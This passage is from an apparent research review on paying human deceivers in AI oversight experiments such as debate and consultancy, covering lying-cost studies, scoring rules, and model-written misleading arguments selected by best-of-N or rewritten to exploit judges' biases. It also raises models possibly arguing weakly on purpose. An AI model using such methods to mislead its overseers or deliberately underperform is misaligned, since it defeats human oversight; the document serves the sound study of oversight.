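The deceivers discussed so far were willing to deceive. Many people are unwilling to lie, at least for small sums. Economists use the term "lying cost" for the money someone will give up to avoid telling a lie. They often measure it with a sender-receiver game, in which the sender knows how much each of two options would pay each player. The receiver must choose between the options but knows only what the sender's message claims. The game is much like a consultancy with a single message and no questions.

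In *Deception*, Gneezy (2005) had senders tell receivers which of two options would earn the receiver more. The false message, if believed, gave the sender more money and the receiver less. A separate group chose directly between the same pairs of payments, so they could take the extra money without lying.

| Sender's gain | Receiver's loss | Senders who lied | People who took the money when no lie was needed |
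|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% | 66% |
| $1 | $10 | 17% | 42% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% | 90% |

When the receiver stood to lose $10, raising the sender's gain from $1 to $10 tripled the share who lied. Twice as many people lied when the receiver's loss was $1 as when it was $10. But in every row, many people who would apparently have taken the money were unwilling to lie for it. Most senders who told the truth were also not doing so to protect themselves from a suspicious receiver, since about four in five receivers followed the message.

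The kind of lie also matters. Lundquist (2009), in *The aversion to lying*, reports that people were more reluctant to tell bigger lies and to break stronger promises. They lied least when they could write messages in their own words. Debaters always write in their own words, so they may be more reluctant to lie than people choosing between two ready-made sentences.

### Lies that nobody can check

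*Lies in disguise* (Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, 2013) used a task with no receiver. Students in Zurich rolled a die in private and reported the result. A report of 1 to 5 paid that many Swiss francs, then worth about 80 US cents each, and a 6 paid nothing. The experimenters could not tell whether any particular student had lied, but if everyone had been honest, about 17% would have reported each number. About 35% reported a 5 and 27% a 4.

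Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi used these frequencies to estimate how many people were honest. Someone who reports a 6 earns nothing, so they are presumably telling the truth. Only about a sixth of honest people roll a 6, so multiplying the share who reported a 6 by six gives an estimate of 39% fully honest. About 20% lied as much as they could, and others lied for less than the maximum, for example by reporting a 4. They suggest that partial liars want to keep a favourable view of themselves or to disguise the lie.

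Tripling the payments barely changed this pattern. People lied slightly less when the money came from another participant, and slightly more when the experimenters could not tell who had reported which number. Students who took part a second time were significantly less honest than beginners, so for lying, too, experience mattered more than higher pay.

A larger body of evidence supports the finding that stakes have little effect on lying. In *Preferences for Truth-Telling*, Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019) combined 90 studies of private reports like these, with more than 44,000 participants. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. That share changed little as the largest possible payment rose from a few cents to $50. After further experiments, Abeler and his colleagues concluded that people want to be honest and to be seen as honest.

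The wish to look honest may explain why higher stakes had so little effect. A person who reports the best-paid number looks more suspicious when it pays $50 than when it pays $1. *Incentives and cheating* (Kajackaite and Gneezy, 2017) tested this with two games. In one, people reported a die roll and won a prize for a particular number, and raising the prize did not make them lie more. In the other, people thought of a number, which nobody could check, then rolled the die and said whether the two matched. People lied more in this version, and larger prizes led to more lies.

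These findings fit together fairly well. Higher pay increases lying when the lie can't be exposed, or when the sender can expect the receiver to believe it and never learn the truth. The effect mostly disappears when a bigger claim makes the person look more like a liar.

### Senders who reveal too much

A sender with no moral objection to lying may still reveal the truth. In *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, Cai and Wang (2006) tested Crawford and Sobel's theory of advisers whose interests differ from those of the people they advise. The sender sees a number and sends a message about it. The receiver then picks an action and earns most by matching the number, while the sender earns most if the action is higher than the number by a fixed amount. If both sides are fully strategic, the messages become less informative as this amount grows, and beyond some point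 the receiver learns nothing from them.

Cai and Wang found that messages became less informative as the players' interests diverged, but always revealed more than the theory allows. Receivers also relied on them more than they should have. One explanation they explore is based on levels of reasoning. It starts with a sender who tells the truth and a receiver who believes it. A sender who thinks one step ahead of that receiver will exaggerate by a predictable amount, and a receiver who notices this can work back to the true number.

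Permission to lie would not help a sender like this, who is already lying but in a way that reveals the truth. More pay might help if it led the sender to think another step ahead. Similarly, in a debate over a story, a consultant who has no qualms about the false answer can still unintentionally show an alert judge where to look by avoiding every passage about one character.

### Does permission to deceive remove the cost?

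Hired deceivers lie on the researchers' instructions, whereas nobody asked Gneezy's senders or the Zurich students to lie. The judge also knows that the adviser may be defending a false answer. Card players who bluff are in much the same position and rarely seem to feel guilty about it. The wish to look honest should therefore matter little, because everyone knows that the experimenters assigned the answer. A weak argument for a false answer may even look worse to the employer than a convincing one.

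In Gneezy's experiment, 52% of people lied for $10, but 90% took the same money when they didn't have to lie. If an instruction to deceive removed people's aversion to lying entirely and left only their concern for the other person, the share who lie should rise from 52% towards 90%. Concern for the judge should also be weak, since a misled judge loses only part of a small bonus or a few points on a leaderboard.

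But if permission made no difference, the 2022 bonuses would have been far too small to motivate lying. In the single-turn study, a bold lie that won ten percentage points more support than a milder argument would have earned the writer only another 25 cents. Only about a third of Gneezy's senders lied for $1, and students in Zurich who honestly reported rolling a 6 gave up as much as $4.

What deceivers wrote suggests that people are much less reluctant to lie when they have permission. The New York consultants discussed when to tell a judge that the story contained no evidence for the other answer, which is an outright lie, and the OpenAI debaters pretended not to understand questions. The freelancers were milder. Some lied, but others took real quotations out of context. They may have wanted to mislead without feeling like liars, as people do when they report a 4 instead of a 5. It could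 also have been good strategy, because a false reading of a real sentence is harder to disprove than an invention. The arguments alone don't show which reason applied.

Researchers could measure any remaining reluctance to lie directly by letting debaters choose between the true and the false answer at different rates of pay, with the chance of winning held equal. The extra pay debaters needed to take the false side, say $2, would measure their reluctance. The higher bonuses for false answers in the 2022 studies don't measure this, because the researchers set those rates themselves to compensate for the harder task.

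People probably differ a great deal in how willing they are to lie, even with permission. About two in five of the Zurich students appear to have been fully honest even though nobody could have caught them. Someone like that may accept a job as a deceiver and then avoid the most damaging lies, perhaps without noticing. Averaging over all the deceivers would hide this and understate what the willing ones can do.

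### Debaters who come to believe their side

People who have to argue for a position may start to believe it, and so avoid the discomfort of lying. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied this at four international debating competitions, with 473 debaters from 58 countries. The organisers announced a motion on a political topic and randomly assigned each team to argue for or against it. After 15 minutes of preparation, and again after the debate, the debaters estimated the probability that statements related to the motion were true. They earned more, on average, if they reported what they believed.

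One motion was that the house regrets the EU's introduction of freedom of movement. The related statement was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought the open-border Schengen area did their country more harm than good. If true, this would help the side supporting the motion. Before debaters learned their sides, those assigned to argue for and against a motion held the same beliefs on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, those arguing for the motion gave factual statements that supported it a probability 7 percentage points higher than those arguing against it did. Debaters also became about 6 points more confident that their side would win the same debate in other rooms. An hour of hearing the opposing arguments did not remove either effect.

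A larger prize made no clear difference to debaters' bias. Schwardmann and colleagues randomly set the prize for accurate beliefs at €5 or €50. The bias in factual beliefs was about the same for both prizes. The bias in confidence was smaller for the larger prize, but not significantly so. The gap in factual beliefs was about 10 points among less experienced debaters and about 4 among more experienced ones, but experience did not reduce the bias in confidence.

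Part of the bias seems to come from preparation. Debaters think of more arguments for their own side and then treat the number of arguments as evidence. In the 2019 version of the study, which covered the first two competitions, this accounted for 29% to 57% of the effect, depending on the measure.

The New York debaters were mostly members of a university debating team, so they were much like the people in this study. Self-persuasion could help a deceiver in two ways. A person who half believes a false answer feels less discomfort about lying when defending it. Some psychologists also think people deceive themselves to deceive others better, because belief removes the nervousness and hesitation that might give them away. The evidence that belief helps persuasion is thin. The 2019 version found no significant link between debaters' beliefs and how persuasive the adjudicators thought they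 were, but when all four competitions were included, debaters whose views happened to fit their assigned side did score higher.

A debater who comes to believe the false answer they are defending could also be a worse stand-in for a deceptive model. A debater who knows the answer is false will look for the passage that disproves it and plan how to keep the judge away from it, while one who believes the answer has less reason to look. The judge then faces a mistaken advocate, which is a different problem from an adviser who knows the truth and hides it.

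I doubt that self-persuasion explains much in the debates over stories. A 7-point gap between the two sides means the average debater moved only about 3 or 4 points, far too little to turn a false answer into a sincere belief. The motions were also chosen to have good arguments on both sides, while most of the reading questions had one right answer that the debaters could check in the text. Self-persuasion seems more likely on the questions about mood or symbolism, where even careful readers disagreed, and among the freelancers, who weren't told which answers were false.

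### Do motivated liars give themselves away?

A larger bonus might also fail because someone with a lot to gain from a lie may become tense or over-rehearsed, and so easier to catch. *Cues to Deception* (DePaulo et al., 2003) combined more than 1,300 measurements of how liars behave differently from people telling the truth. Most of the supposed signs of lying were weak or absent. The signs that existed were stronger when liars were motivated to succeed, especially if success reflected on what kind of person they were. Money strengthened them less. On this evidence, a debater's pride in a leaderboard is more likely to cause visible nerves than a cash bonus is.

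Judges aren't necessarily better at catching liars who are more motivated. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) reviewed studies with more than 24,000 judges, who were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. People who badly wanted to be believed tended to look dishonest whether or not they were lying, so a judge who distrusted them would also reject some true statements.

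Most of this research used speech or video, while the debates took place in writing. Writing hides the voice and face, and gives the liar time to revise. In *See No Evil*, Hancock, Woodworth and Goorha (2010) had pairs of people talk either face to face or by typed messages, and gave some of the liars a reason to care about succeeding. These motivated liars were more successful when they typed than when they talked face to face. This is one experiment on short conversations between students, but it suggests that the harm from trying too hard comes largely from what a listener can see and hear.

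The New York judges also had only written words to judge by, yet they did much better than 54%, even in consultancies, probably because they could demand quotations and compare them with the claims. A deceiver who prepares more thoroughly gives such judges fewer chances to catch a lie, and a bonus can encourage that preparation. In written experiments, higher pay is therefore more likely to make lies harder to catch than easier.

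## What payment scheme would draw out the best deception people can manage?

Extra pay improves a lie only if a better lie earns more. A payment scheme is incentive-compatible if people earn the most by doing what the researcher wants. Both the deceiver and the judge need such a scheme. The deceiver should earn the most by misleading as many judges as possible, and the judge by working out the answer and honestly reporting how sure they are. If the deceiver's bonus depends on what the judge reports, a judge who exaggerates or hedges also distorts the deceiver's pay.

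### What a better lie is worth

The simplest scheme for the deceiver is a piece rate, a fixed bonus for each misled judge. What matters for effort is how much the expected bonus grows when the deceiver tries harder. Suppose that a deceiver earns £10 if the judge picks the false answer, and that trying harder lifts the chance of this from 10% to 12%. The extra effort is worth

£10 × (0.12 − 0.10) = £0.20.

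A £10 prize gives the deceiver little reason to do the extra work. The deceiver can expect to win £1 on average without it, and the extra work raises that by only 20p, which is £1.20 an hour if it takes ten minutes.

Showing the same argument to more judges makes the work more worthwhile. With twenty judges and £10 for each one misled, the same two percentage points are worth £4, or £24 an hour. The average bonus is then £24 per argument, of which the deceiver would have earned £20 anyway. Researchers could avoid most of this cost by showing the question to a second group of judges without the false argument. If 10% of that group choose the false answer, the researchers can expect two of the twenty judges to be wrong regardless, and pay £10 only for each misled judge beyond two. The average bonus falls to £4, but one more misled judge still adds £10. This works exactly only if the researchers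 deduct money from base pay when fewer than two judges are wrong. If the bonus stops at zero instead, they save less.

Subtracting a baseline would have made a large difference in the single-turn study, where judges chose the false answer almost as often without the arguments as with them. Most of the bonuses writers earned for false answers were therefore probably for votes their arguments had not caused.

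Base pay needs to change too, because a flat fee per story encourages deceivers to finish quickly instead of working for the bonus. Researchers could instead pay for a fixed block of time, such as an hour per argument, with no other paid work available until the hour is over. Deceivers would then lose no income by working more carefully, though they would still face some mental strain. They should also know for certain which answer is false.

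### Should near misses count?

A piece rate pays nothing for a lie that raises the judge's confidence in the false answer from 5% to 45%, even though the lie nearly worked. Pay that rises with the judge's stated confidence rewards this progress and gives the deceiver more feedback from each judge.

But the exact formula matters, because the New York debaters' logarithmic score penalised bad losses so heavily that a timid defence could score higher than a bold one. Paying a fixed amount for each percentage point of confidence removes this problem. In the earlier example, the bold lie left the judge 90% confident half the time and 5% confident otherwise, so it would average 47.5 points, against 30 for the timid defence.

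But this formula can also pay a deceiver more for making judges unsure than for misleading them. A deceiver who brings every judge to 45% confidence in the wrong answer earns 45 points per judge without misleading anyone. One who misleads 40% of judges, bringing them to 95% and leaving the rest at 5%, earns an average of only 41 points per judge. If researchers want to know how often judges reach the wrong verdict, most of the bonus should depend on the verdict and a smaller part on confidence.

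### Paying people to beat each other

In a debate, researchers can split a fixed sum between the two debaters according to the judge's final odds, so whatever one gains the other loses. This zero-sum pay gives both debaters equal reason to try, which helps when testing whether debate works. It is less useful for finding out how good the lies can get, because a larger sum motivates both sides, and the judge's error rate may stay the same even if the lies improve a lot. Two debaters who know each other might also both relax, since their chances stay about the same if each works half as hard. To measure the effect of pay on deception, researchers should keep the honest debater's pay fixed and vary only the deceiver's.

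Tournament pay gives prizes only to the best-ranked participants. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, showed that in theory it can motivate people as well as pay for output does, provided they don't mind risk. Van Dijk, Sonnemans and van Winden (1998), in *Incentive Systems in a Real Effort Experiment*, found that people doing demanding computer tasks put in more effort under tournaments than under individual pay, but that their effort varied more. In a field experiment, Miller, Petrie and Segal (2019), in *Does Workplace Competition Increase Labor Supply?*, found that a tournament prize raised work time and effort by more than 80%. A piece rate and a smaller tournament prize led to similar effort, so offering some bonus for results seems to have mattered more than its size or form.

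People who expect to lose a contest may stop trying, which *Invoking Social Comparison to Improve Performance by Ranking Employees* calls the "discouragement effect". But in the experiment by van Dijk and colleagues, the less able workers tried very hard and pushed the others to work harder. A researcher worried about discouragement can combine a prize with a piece rate. *Incentives and compensation schemes* reports that pay based on both relative and absolute performance drew more effort than either a tournament or a piece rate alone.

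Uneven effort matters less to someone looking for an upper bound on deception than it would to an employer. If a large prize makes eight of ten deceivers give up and two spend weeks on their lies, the average result may fall while the best result improves, and the best result is the better evidence about a capable model. A single large prize also favours bold lies, because second place and last place both win nothing.

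However, the winner's score will usually overstate their skill. Suppose ten equally good deceivers each mislead 30% of judges in the long run, and each faces twenty judges. By luck alone, the top scorer will typically mislead about 45%. The researchers therefore need to retest the winner on new judges and report the second result.

Bonuses for reaching a target, such as misleading half of the judges, may also encourage cheating. In *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?*, people solved anagrams under a target, a piece rate or a tournament. They found about as many words under each scheme, but falsely claimed extra words significantly more often under the target. A deceiver who is one vote short of a target might be tempted to break the rules of the debate, for example by inventing a quotation. In 2026, researchers who tied people's bonuses to an AI's performance also set a kind of target.

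### Paying judges to say what they believe

A judge who states a probability needs a reason to state the true one. Suppose that the judge earns £q for giving probability q to the answer that turns out to be right. This seems fair, but a judge who is 60% sure earns an average of £0.60 by saying 100% and only £0.52 by saying 60%. A proper scoring rule is one under which people expect to earn most by reporting what they believe. One example pays

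1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right, and 1 − q² if it is wrong.

If the judge's real belief is π, the average payment changes with q at the rate 2(π − q). The payment rises until q reaches π and falls after that, so the judge earns the most on average by reporting honestly. The New York judges' logarithmic score was also proper, apart from the small deduction for each extra round, although their pay didn't depend on the score.

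The two-turn study by Parrish and colleagues used a coarser version of the same idea, giving judges a slider with three levels of confidence for each answer and a middle position for abstaining. The table shows what each position paid and how sure a judge had to be for that position to pay best on average. I calculated these ranges from the bonuses.

| Slider position | First schedule: if right / if wrong | Pays best when the judge is | Revised schedule: if right / if wrong | Pays best when the judge is |
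|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | $0.15 either way | less than 57% sure | $0.20 either way | less than 71% sure |
| Slightly confident | $0.30 / −$0.05 | 57% to 62.5% sure | $0.35 / −$0.17 | 71% to 76% sure |
| Moderately confident | $0.45 / −$0.30 | 62.5% to 67% sure | $0.40 / −$0.33 | 76% to 81% sure |
| Completely confident | $0.60 / −$0.60 | more than 67% sure | $0.45 / −$0.55 | more than 81% sure |

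For example, under the first schedule a judge with probability p of being right should choose "slightly confident" over abstaining when

0.30p − 0.05(1 − p) > 0.15,

which means when p is above 57%. Parrish and colleagues compared the positions in steps of five percentage points, which is why they describe the two thresholds for answering as 60% and 75%.

Under the first schedule, judges abstained less often than they should have. One likely reason is that guessing cost them only 2.5 cents on average. A judge who had no idea and moved the slider one step expected to earn 12.5 cents, compared with 15 cents for abstaining. Judges also had reasons unrelated to the bonus. In a survey that 28 of them answered for $5, several said they disliked looking indecisive or thought their job was to pick whichever answer sounded more correct.

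The revised schedule raised the cost of the same blind guess from 2.5 to 11 cents. The researchers also told judges that deciding when to abstain was a key part of the task, and promised not to drop anyone for abstaining often. Among judges who had read only the opening arguments, abstentions rose from 6.8% to 26.1%. Since the payments and the message changed together, it isn't clear how much each contributed.

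If a judge's abstention earns the deceiver the full bonus, as it did in the two-turn study, a deceiver facing judges on the revised schedule could earn it just by making the question confusing. Researchers who want to know how often people accept a false answer should pay the deceiver less for an abstention than for a wrong verdict, or pay nothing for it.

### When a correct scheme misleads people

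Even a scheme that is correct in theory can fail in practice. Many economists now use the binarized scoring rule, which pays people in chances of winning a fixed prize instead of in money. *The Binarized Scoring Rule* explains that this makes honest reporting the best strategy whatever people's attitude to risk. A cautious person paid in money might hedge to avoid a small payment, but when there is only one prize, it makes sense to maximise the chance of winning it.

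Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this rule in a task where they knew the right report. They told students at the University of Pittsburgh the probability that a computer had picked a red urn rather than a blue one, and asked for that probability back. The prize was $8. If the true figure was 80%, these were some of the options:

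| Reported chance of red | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Students gave false reports 41.5% of the time when they could see their chances of winning for each report, compared with 21.7% when the researchers told them only that honest reports gave them the best chance. The extra false reports mostly moved towards 50%. Some students explained that reporting 50% guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn came up. Students who reported 70% instead of 80% lowered their chance of winning by one percentage point, worth 8 cents.

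In another group, students learned their chances of winning only through feedback after each round. Their false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning reduced false reports somewhat, but they remained more common than when the researchers gave no figures. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* reanalysed the data and confirmed the bias towards the centre.

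The bias can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment in which men's greater overconfidence helped explain why more men than women chose to compete. They found the same result when participants weren't given figures on the incentives, but the gap in confidence disappeared when participants were given them.

These students hedged too much, and the judges in the two-turn study abstained too little. In both cases, the wrong report cost only a few cents, so other motives could easily decide what people reported. Making mistakes more expensive would help, and so would telling people plainly that honesty pays best. Judges may not need complicated incentives. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* summarises a comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, in which such incentives did not always give better data online than simply asking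 people what they believed.

Danz and colleagues propose two tests of whether a scheme works in practice. The first is whether people report more honestly when they know the incentives. The second is whether most people choose the option that is supposed to be best when they see only the payments. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, a later review by the same economists, covers many such tests.

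The second test would be easy to adapt for deceivers. Researchers could describe a bold lie and a timid one, give the judge's likely confidence after each, and ask deceivers which they would submit under the bonus scheme. If most choose the timid lie even though the bold one misleads more judges, researchers should change the scheme before running the experiment.

### Paying only for attacks that work

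Researchers who collect difficult test questions for language models have long had a similar problem, because they need people to find inputs that fool a model and often reward only the inputs that do. In *Adversarial NLI*, a dataset by Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), online workers read a passage and wrote a statement to fit an assigned label (true, false or undecided given the passage), trying to make a model misclassify it. They saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and could try up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones.

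At least two other people then had to confirm the worker's label, and only confirmed successes earned a bonus. Pay rose in later rounds as the models improved.

| Round | Statements the model got wrong | Of all statements, confirmed model errors | Average attempts | Average time per confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7% | 18.3% | 3.4 | 199 seconds |
| 2 | 16.6% | 8.1% | 6.4 | 355 seconds |
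| 3 | 17.5% | 8.6% | 6.4 | 284 seconds |

In the last two rounds, about half of the apparent successes were not confirmed. A bonus paid without confirmation would have rewarded mislabelled statements as much as ones that fooled the model. Other projects have needed similar checks. In *Beat the AI* (2020), people kept writing questions until they beat a model, but the researchers still validated the winning questions. *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* (2022) found that when the platform automatically judged whether a question had fooled the model, it was sometimes wrong in either direction.

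In experiments with human deceivers, researchers should also have careful readers confirm that an answer is false before paying a bonus for it. Some of the "false" answers to the reading questions were debatable, and a deceiver who can choose among questions will prefer those with debatable answers because they are the easiest to win.

Repeated attempts also affect what a success rate means. If each attempt had an independent 8.6% chance of producing a confirmed error, ten attempts would produce at least one about 59% of the time. Real attempts on the same passage aren't independent, but a persistent attacker will still succeed much more often than the rate per attempt suggests. A deceiver can't try ten lies on the same human judge, but they could test drafts on other judges, or on a model, and submit only the best one.

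A quality requirement can sometimes substitute for a bonus. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model at OpenAI to find errors in code, and had contractors plant subtle bugs to test it. The contractors could run a critic model on their work, and the researchers asked them to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The paper describes no bonus for success, and the researchers did not strictly enforce the rule. Even so, the bugs became noticeably subtler and harder for both the research team and the models to find. The researchers also updated the critic twice, so that contractors checked their bugs against a stronger model.

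The requirement gave a contractor whose bug got past the critic once in three attempts no reason to look for one that would get past it every time. A minimum standard can rule out careless work, but someone who has met it needs a further reward to keep improving.

### When a bonus has two goals

A payment scheme could also reward variety, so that deceivers don't all use the same trick. Walter (2026), in *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems*, tested a variety bonus for red teamers, people who look for ways to make a model misbehave. In two online experiments, with 521 and 554 participants, Walter asked people to get abusive text out of a small language model in three separate chats. Software scored each reply for how abusive it was and how much it differed from the replies others in the same group had already obtained.

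The control group's bonus depended only on abusiveness, while the other group's depended on abusiveness multiplied by novelty. In the first experiment, novelty ranged from 0 to 1, so the other group could earn no more than the control group for the same level of abuse. In the second experiment, novelty ranged from 1 to 2, so that group earned at least as much.

| Experiment | Bonus depended on | Abusiveness | Novelty | Combined score |
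|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower pay for the novelty group | Abusiveness | 0.222 | 0.370 | 0.092 |
| | Abusiveness × novelty | 0.160 | 0.374 | 0.072 |
| Higher pay for the novelty group | Abusiveness | 0.241 | 0.354 | 0.097 |
| | Abusiveness × novelty | 0.187 | 0.358 | 0.079 |

The novelty bonus made replies less abusive without making them clearly more novel, so it lowered the combined score it was meant to raise. Lower effort does not seem to explain this, because the bonus still lowered the score in the second experiment, where the two groups sent about the same number of messages per chat (9.5 and 9.7).

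Among replies abusive enough to matter, those from the novelty group were generally more varied. Walter therefore recommends rewarding novelty only when a reply meets a minimum standard of harmfulness. For deception, this would mean paying people first for misleading judges, and adding a bonus for originality only when the lie worked.

Participants with above-median bonuses produced nearly all of the combined score in both groups. Some difference was expected, because Walter divided people by how much they had earned, but this one was large. The novelty bonus didn't help the better performers either. As with the students in Haifa, choosing the right people may matter more than adjusting the bonus.

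### How to tell whether deceivers held back

A well-designed scheme still doesn't prove that people tried as hard as they could. The most direct test is to randomly assign each false argument a low or high bonus and tell the deceiver which it is before work begins. The judges shouldn't know which bonus applied. If the better-paid arguments mislead more judges, the deceivers were holding back at the lower rate, and the result at that rate can't be an upper bound.

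The high bonus has to be large enough to make extra work worthwhile. If extra effort is worth £1.20 an hour, doubling the bonus raises that to only £2.40. Offering each deceiver both rates keeps differences in ability from affecting the comparison, but deceivers may save their energy for the better-paid arguments, which would exaggerate the effect of pay. Giving each deceiver only one rate avoids this but requires many more deceivers.

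Such a test also needs a lot of judges. Suppose that judges are wrong 30% of the time at the low bonus, and that the researchers want to detect a rise to 35%. By convention, they accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The usual formula for the number of judgements at each bonus level is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

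where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. Here it gives

n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.2275) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,370.

The experiment would need about 2,740 judgements in total. Detecting a rise from 30% to 40% would take only about 350 at each level. With 150 at each level, roughly the number of human debates in the New York study, the 95% interval around the difference would extend about 11 percentage points either way, so finding no significant effect would be very weak evidence that there is none.

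The figure of 1,370 holds only if the judgements are independent. Five judges who read the same argument will tend to agree, because some arguments and questions are more misleading than others. If their judgements have a correlation of 0.1, the number needed at each level rises by 40%, to about 1,920. Judgements of the same deceiver's work also tend to be alike, which can raise the number further.

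Tests on this scale are realistic only for short written arguments. Each New York debate took about two hours of people's time, so 2,740 of them would take nearly 5,500 hours. The judges in the single-turn study spent about a minute on each question, so 2,740 judgements would take about 46 hours, plus the time to write the arguments.

Logging how long deceivers work helps explain the result. If a higher bonus makes them work longer but they mislead no more judges, the extra work isn't improving their lies. If the bonus changes neither, they may already be working as hard as they can, or the bonus may still be too small. Time is an imperfect measure, since someone may leave a page open or think harder without taking longer. Walter therefore also counted messages and words, and researchers studying written lies could record drafts and which passages a deceiver opened.

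Researchers can also pay an expert to improve on the deceiver's argument. Graders in the two-turn study considered whether they could think of a more convincing argument than the writer's, but no judges read their alternatives. A stronger test would show judges the expert's version and pay the expert a bonus that depends on how many more judges it misleads than the original. If the expert's version does much better, the original deceiver missed something through lack of effort or ability. If it does no better, that suggests the original was hard to improve on, but only with lies this expert could find.

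Finally, deceivers should practise and see their results before the final experiment. Different judges should take part in the practice rounds, so that the final judges haven't already learned the deceivers' habits. The researchers should keep the questions comparable across rounds and plot the share of judges misled in each one. If that share rises from 20% to 30% over ten rounds and is still rising in the last one, the experiment ended too early to show where the deceivers would have stopped improving.

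## How did arguments written by models compare in tests of oversight?

Since 2024, models have written the misleading arguments in most tests of oversight. Researchers don't have to motivate a model with a fee or a leaderboard, and it will write sixteen drafts of an argument for the same false answer if asked. But companies train their models to be honest, so a model that argues weakly for a false answer may be capable of arguing much better. Researchers therefore still have to check whether it is trying hard enough, as they did with freelancers.

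In the 2023 New York study, students and GPT-4 wrote arguments for the same judges, and GPT-4 was the worse liar. None of the studies below also had people write arguments for the same judges, so the later models can be compared with human deceivers only across different questions, judges and rules.

### What takes the place of pay

Researchers cannot motivate a model with a bonus as they can a person, so they have to elicit stronger arguments through better prompts, more attempts or further training. A model given a short prompt and a single attempt is much like a freelancer given four minutes per argument.

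One common method is best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N drafts and a second model picks the most persuasive. Suppose that the persuasiveness of the drafts follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, and that the second model's ratings have a correlation of r with the real judge's reaction. On average, the chosen draft is then more persuasive than a typical one by

r × s × m(N),

where m(N) is how far the best of N random draws lies above the mean, in standard deviations. For 16 drafts m is about 1.8, and for 1,000 drafts it is about 3.2, so sixty times as much writing less than doubles the gain. Extra drafts have diminishing returns, as larger bonuses do. They help very little if the second model is bad at predicting the judge, and they can't produce a kind of lie that the model never writes.

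Arguments chosen with the help of models can sway people too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches in ways meant to exploit a bias, for example by adding jargon. They kept only the versions that moved at least one of six model judges towards that side and none away from it. These versions moved human judges towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right.

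### Sixteen drafts of every argument

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had models debate the same kind of reading questions that the New York students had debated. Again, judges couldn't open the story, but labels showed which quotations were genuine. Each debate had three rounds. Debaters could write 150 words per round and consultants 300, so judges had about as much to read from two debaters as from one consultant.

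In the strongest version, GPT-4-Turbo wrote sixteen drafts of each argument, and another copy that couldn't see the story chose among them. The table shows how often judges picked the right answer.

| Judges | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The human results come from 21 judges who had passed a training and selection phase and made 953 judgements in the final phase. After the initial training, nobody told them whether their answers were right, so they had less chance than the New York judges to learn the deceivers' habits. Being able to question the debaters made no difference to their accuracy.

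Khan and colleagues also compared debaters of different strengths, using model judges. As debaters became more persuasive, judges became more accurate, because the side with the right answer improved more. In consultancy, more drafts helped consultants with false answers more than those with true ones, and accuracy fell. The researchers suggest that training had already made the models good at defending true answers but left them poor at defending false ones, so the weaker side had more room to improve when choosing among many drafts. A person who had been holding back would show the same pattern when offered a larger bonus.

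People judged only the most persuasive debaters and consultants, so it is unclear whether these trends hold for human judges. Model judges are a doubtful substitute, especially in consultancy, where they did little better than guessing while people were right 78% of the time.

The New York judges were four points less accurate than Khan and colleagues' judges in both debate and consultancy. This could mean that the students were better liars than GPT-4-Turbo, but the questions also differed. Khan and colleagues used only questions that every careful reader had answered correctly and rated as unambiguous. In New York, flawed questions lowered judges' accuracy by up to about 7.5 points. If those errors would have happened whatever the debaters did, the arguments account for only about 8.5 points of New York's 16% error rate, compared with 12 points for the models. The ranking of students and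 models therefore depends on how one treats the flawed questions.

In both studies, weak arguments from the honest side were a common cause of errors in debate. Khan and colleagues read every debate that a human judge got wrong and found that the honest model had most often chosen poor quotations. Their models were "far from optimal" even when arguing the honest side, where honesty training should have helped.

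### More subjects and weaker judges

In the reading task, the judge's only disadvantage is not having seen the text. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used nine sets of questions, including some on mathematics, logic, science and images. Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 argued, and models of equal or lesser ability judged.

Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy on every set of questions. Compared with having the judge answer alone, debate helped when the judge couldn't see a text that the debaters had read, but it gave a weaker judge little or no advantage on most other questions. Kenton and colleagues warn that consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat, because the consultant has to argue for a false answer half the time.

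Choosing the best of several drafts also had little effect on accuracy, but this doesn't show that elicitation failed. Accuracy can stay the same if both debaters improve equally, as it can when researchers pay both human debaters more. A second model that predicts the judge badly would also produce this result.

In another version, the consultant chose which answer to defend, and the judge believed it about equally often whether its choice was right or wrong. Judges were much better at spotting the model's wrong choices when it had an opponent. A consultant that chooses the wrong answer is probably mistaken, not lying, so its errors resemble those of a debater who has come to believe a false answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also doesn't assign models false answers to defend. It tests whether a weaker judge can correctly reward a stronger model's answers, partly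 so that forced lying doesn't put consultancy at a disadvantage.

### Debaters trained to win

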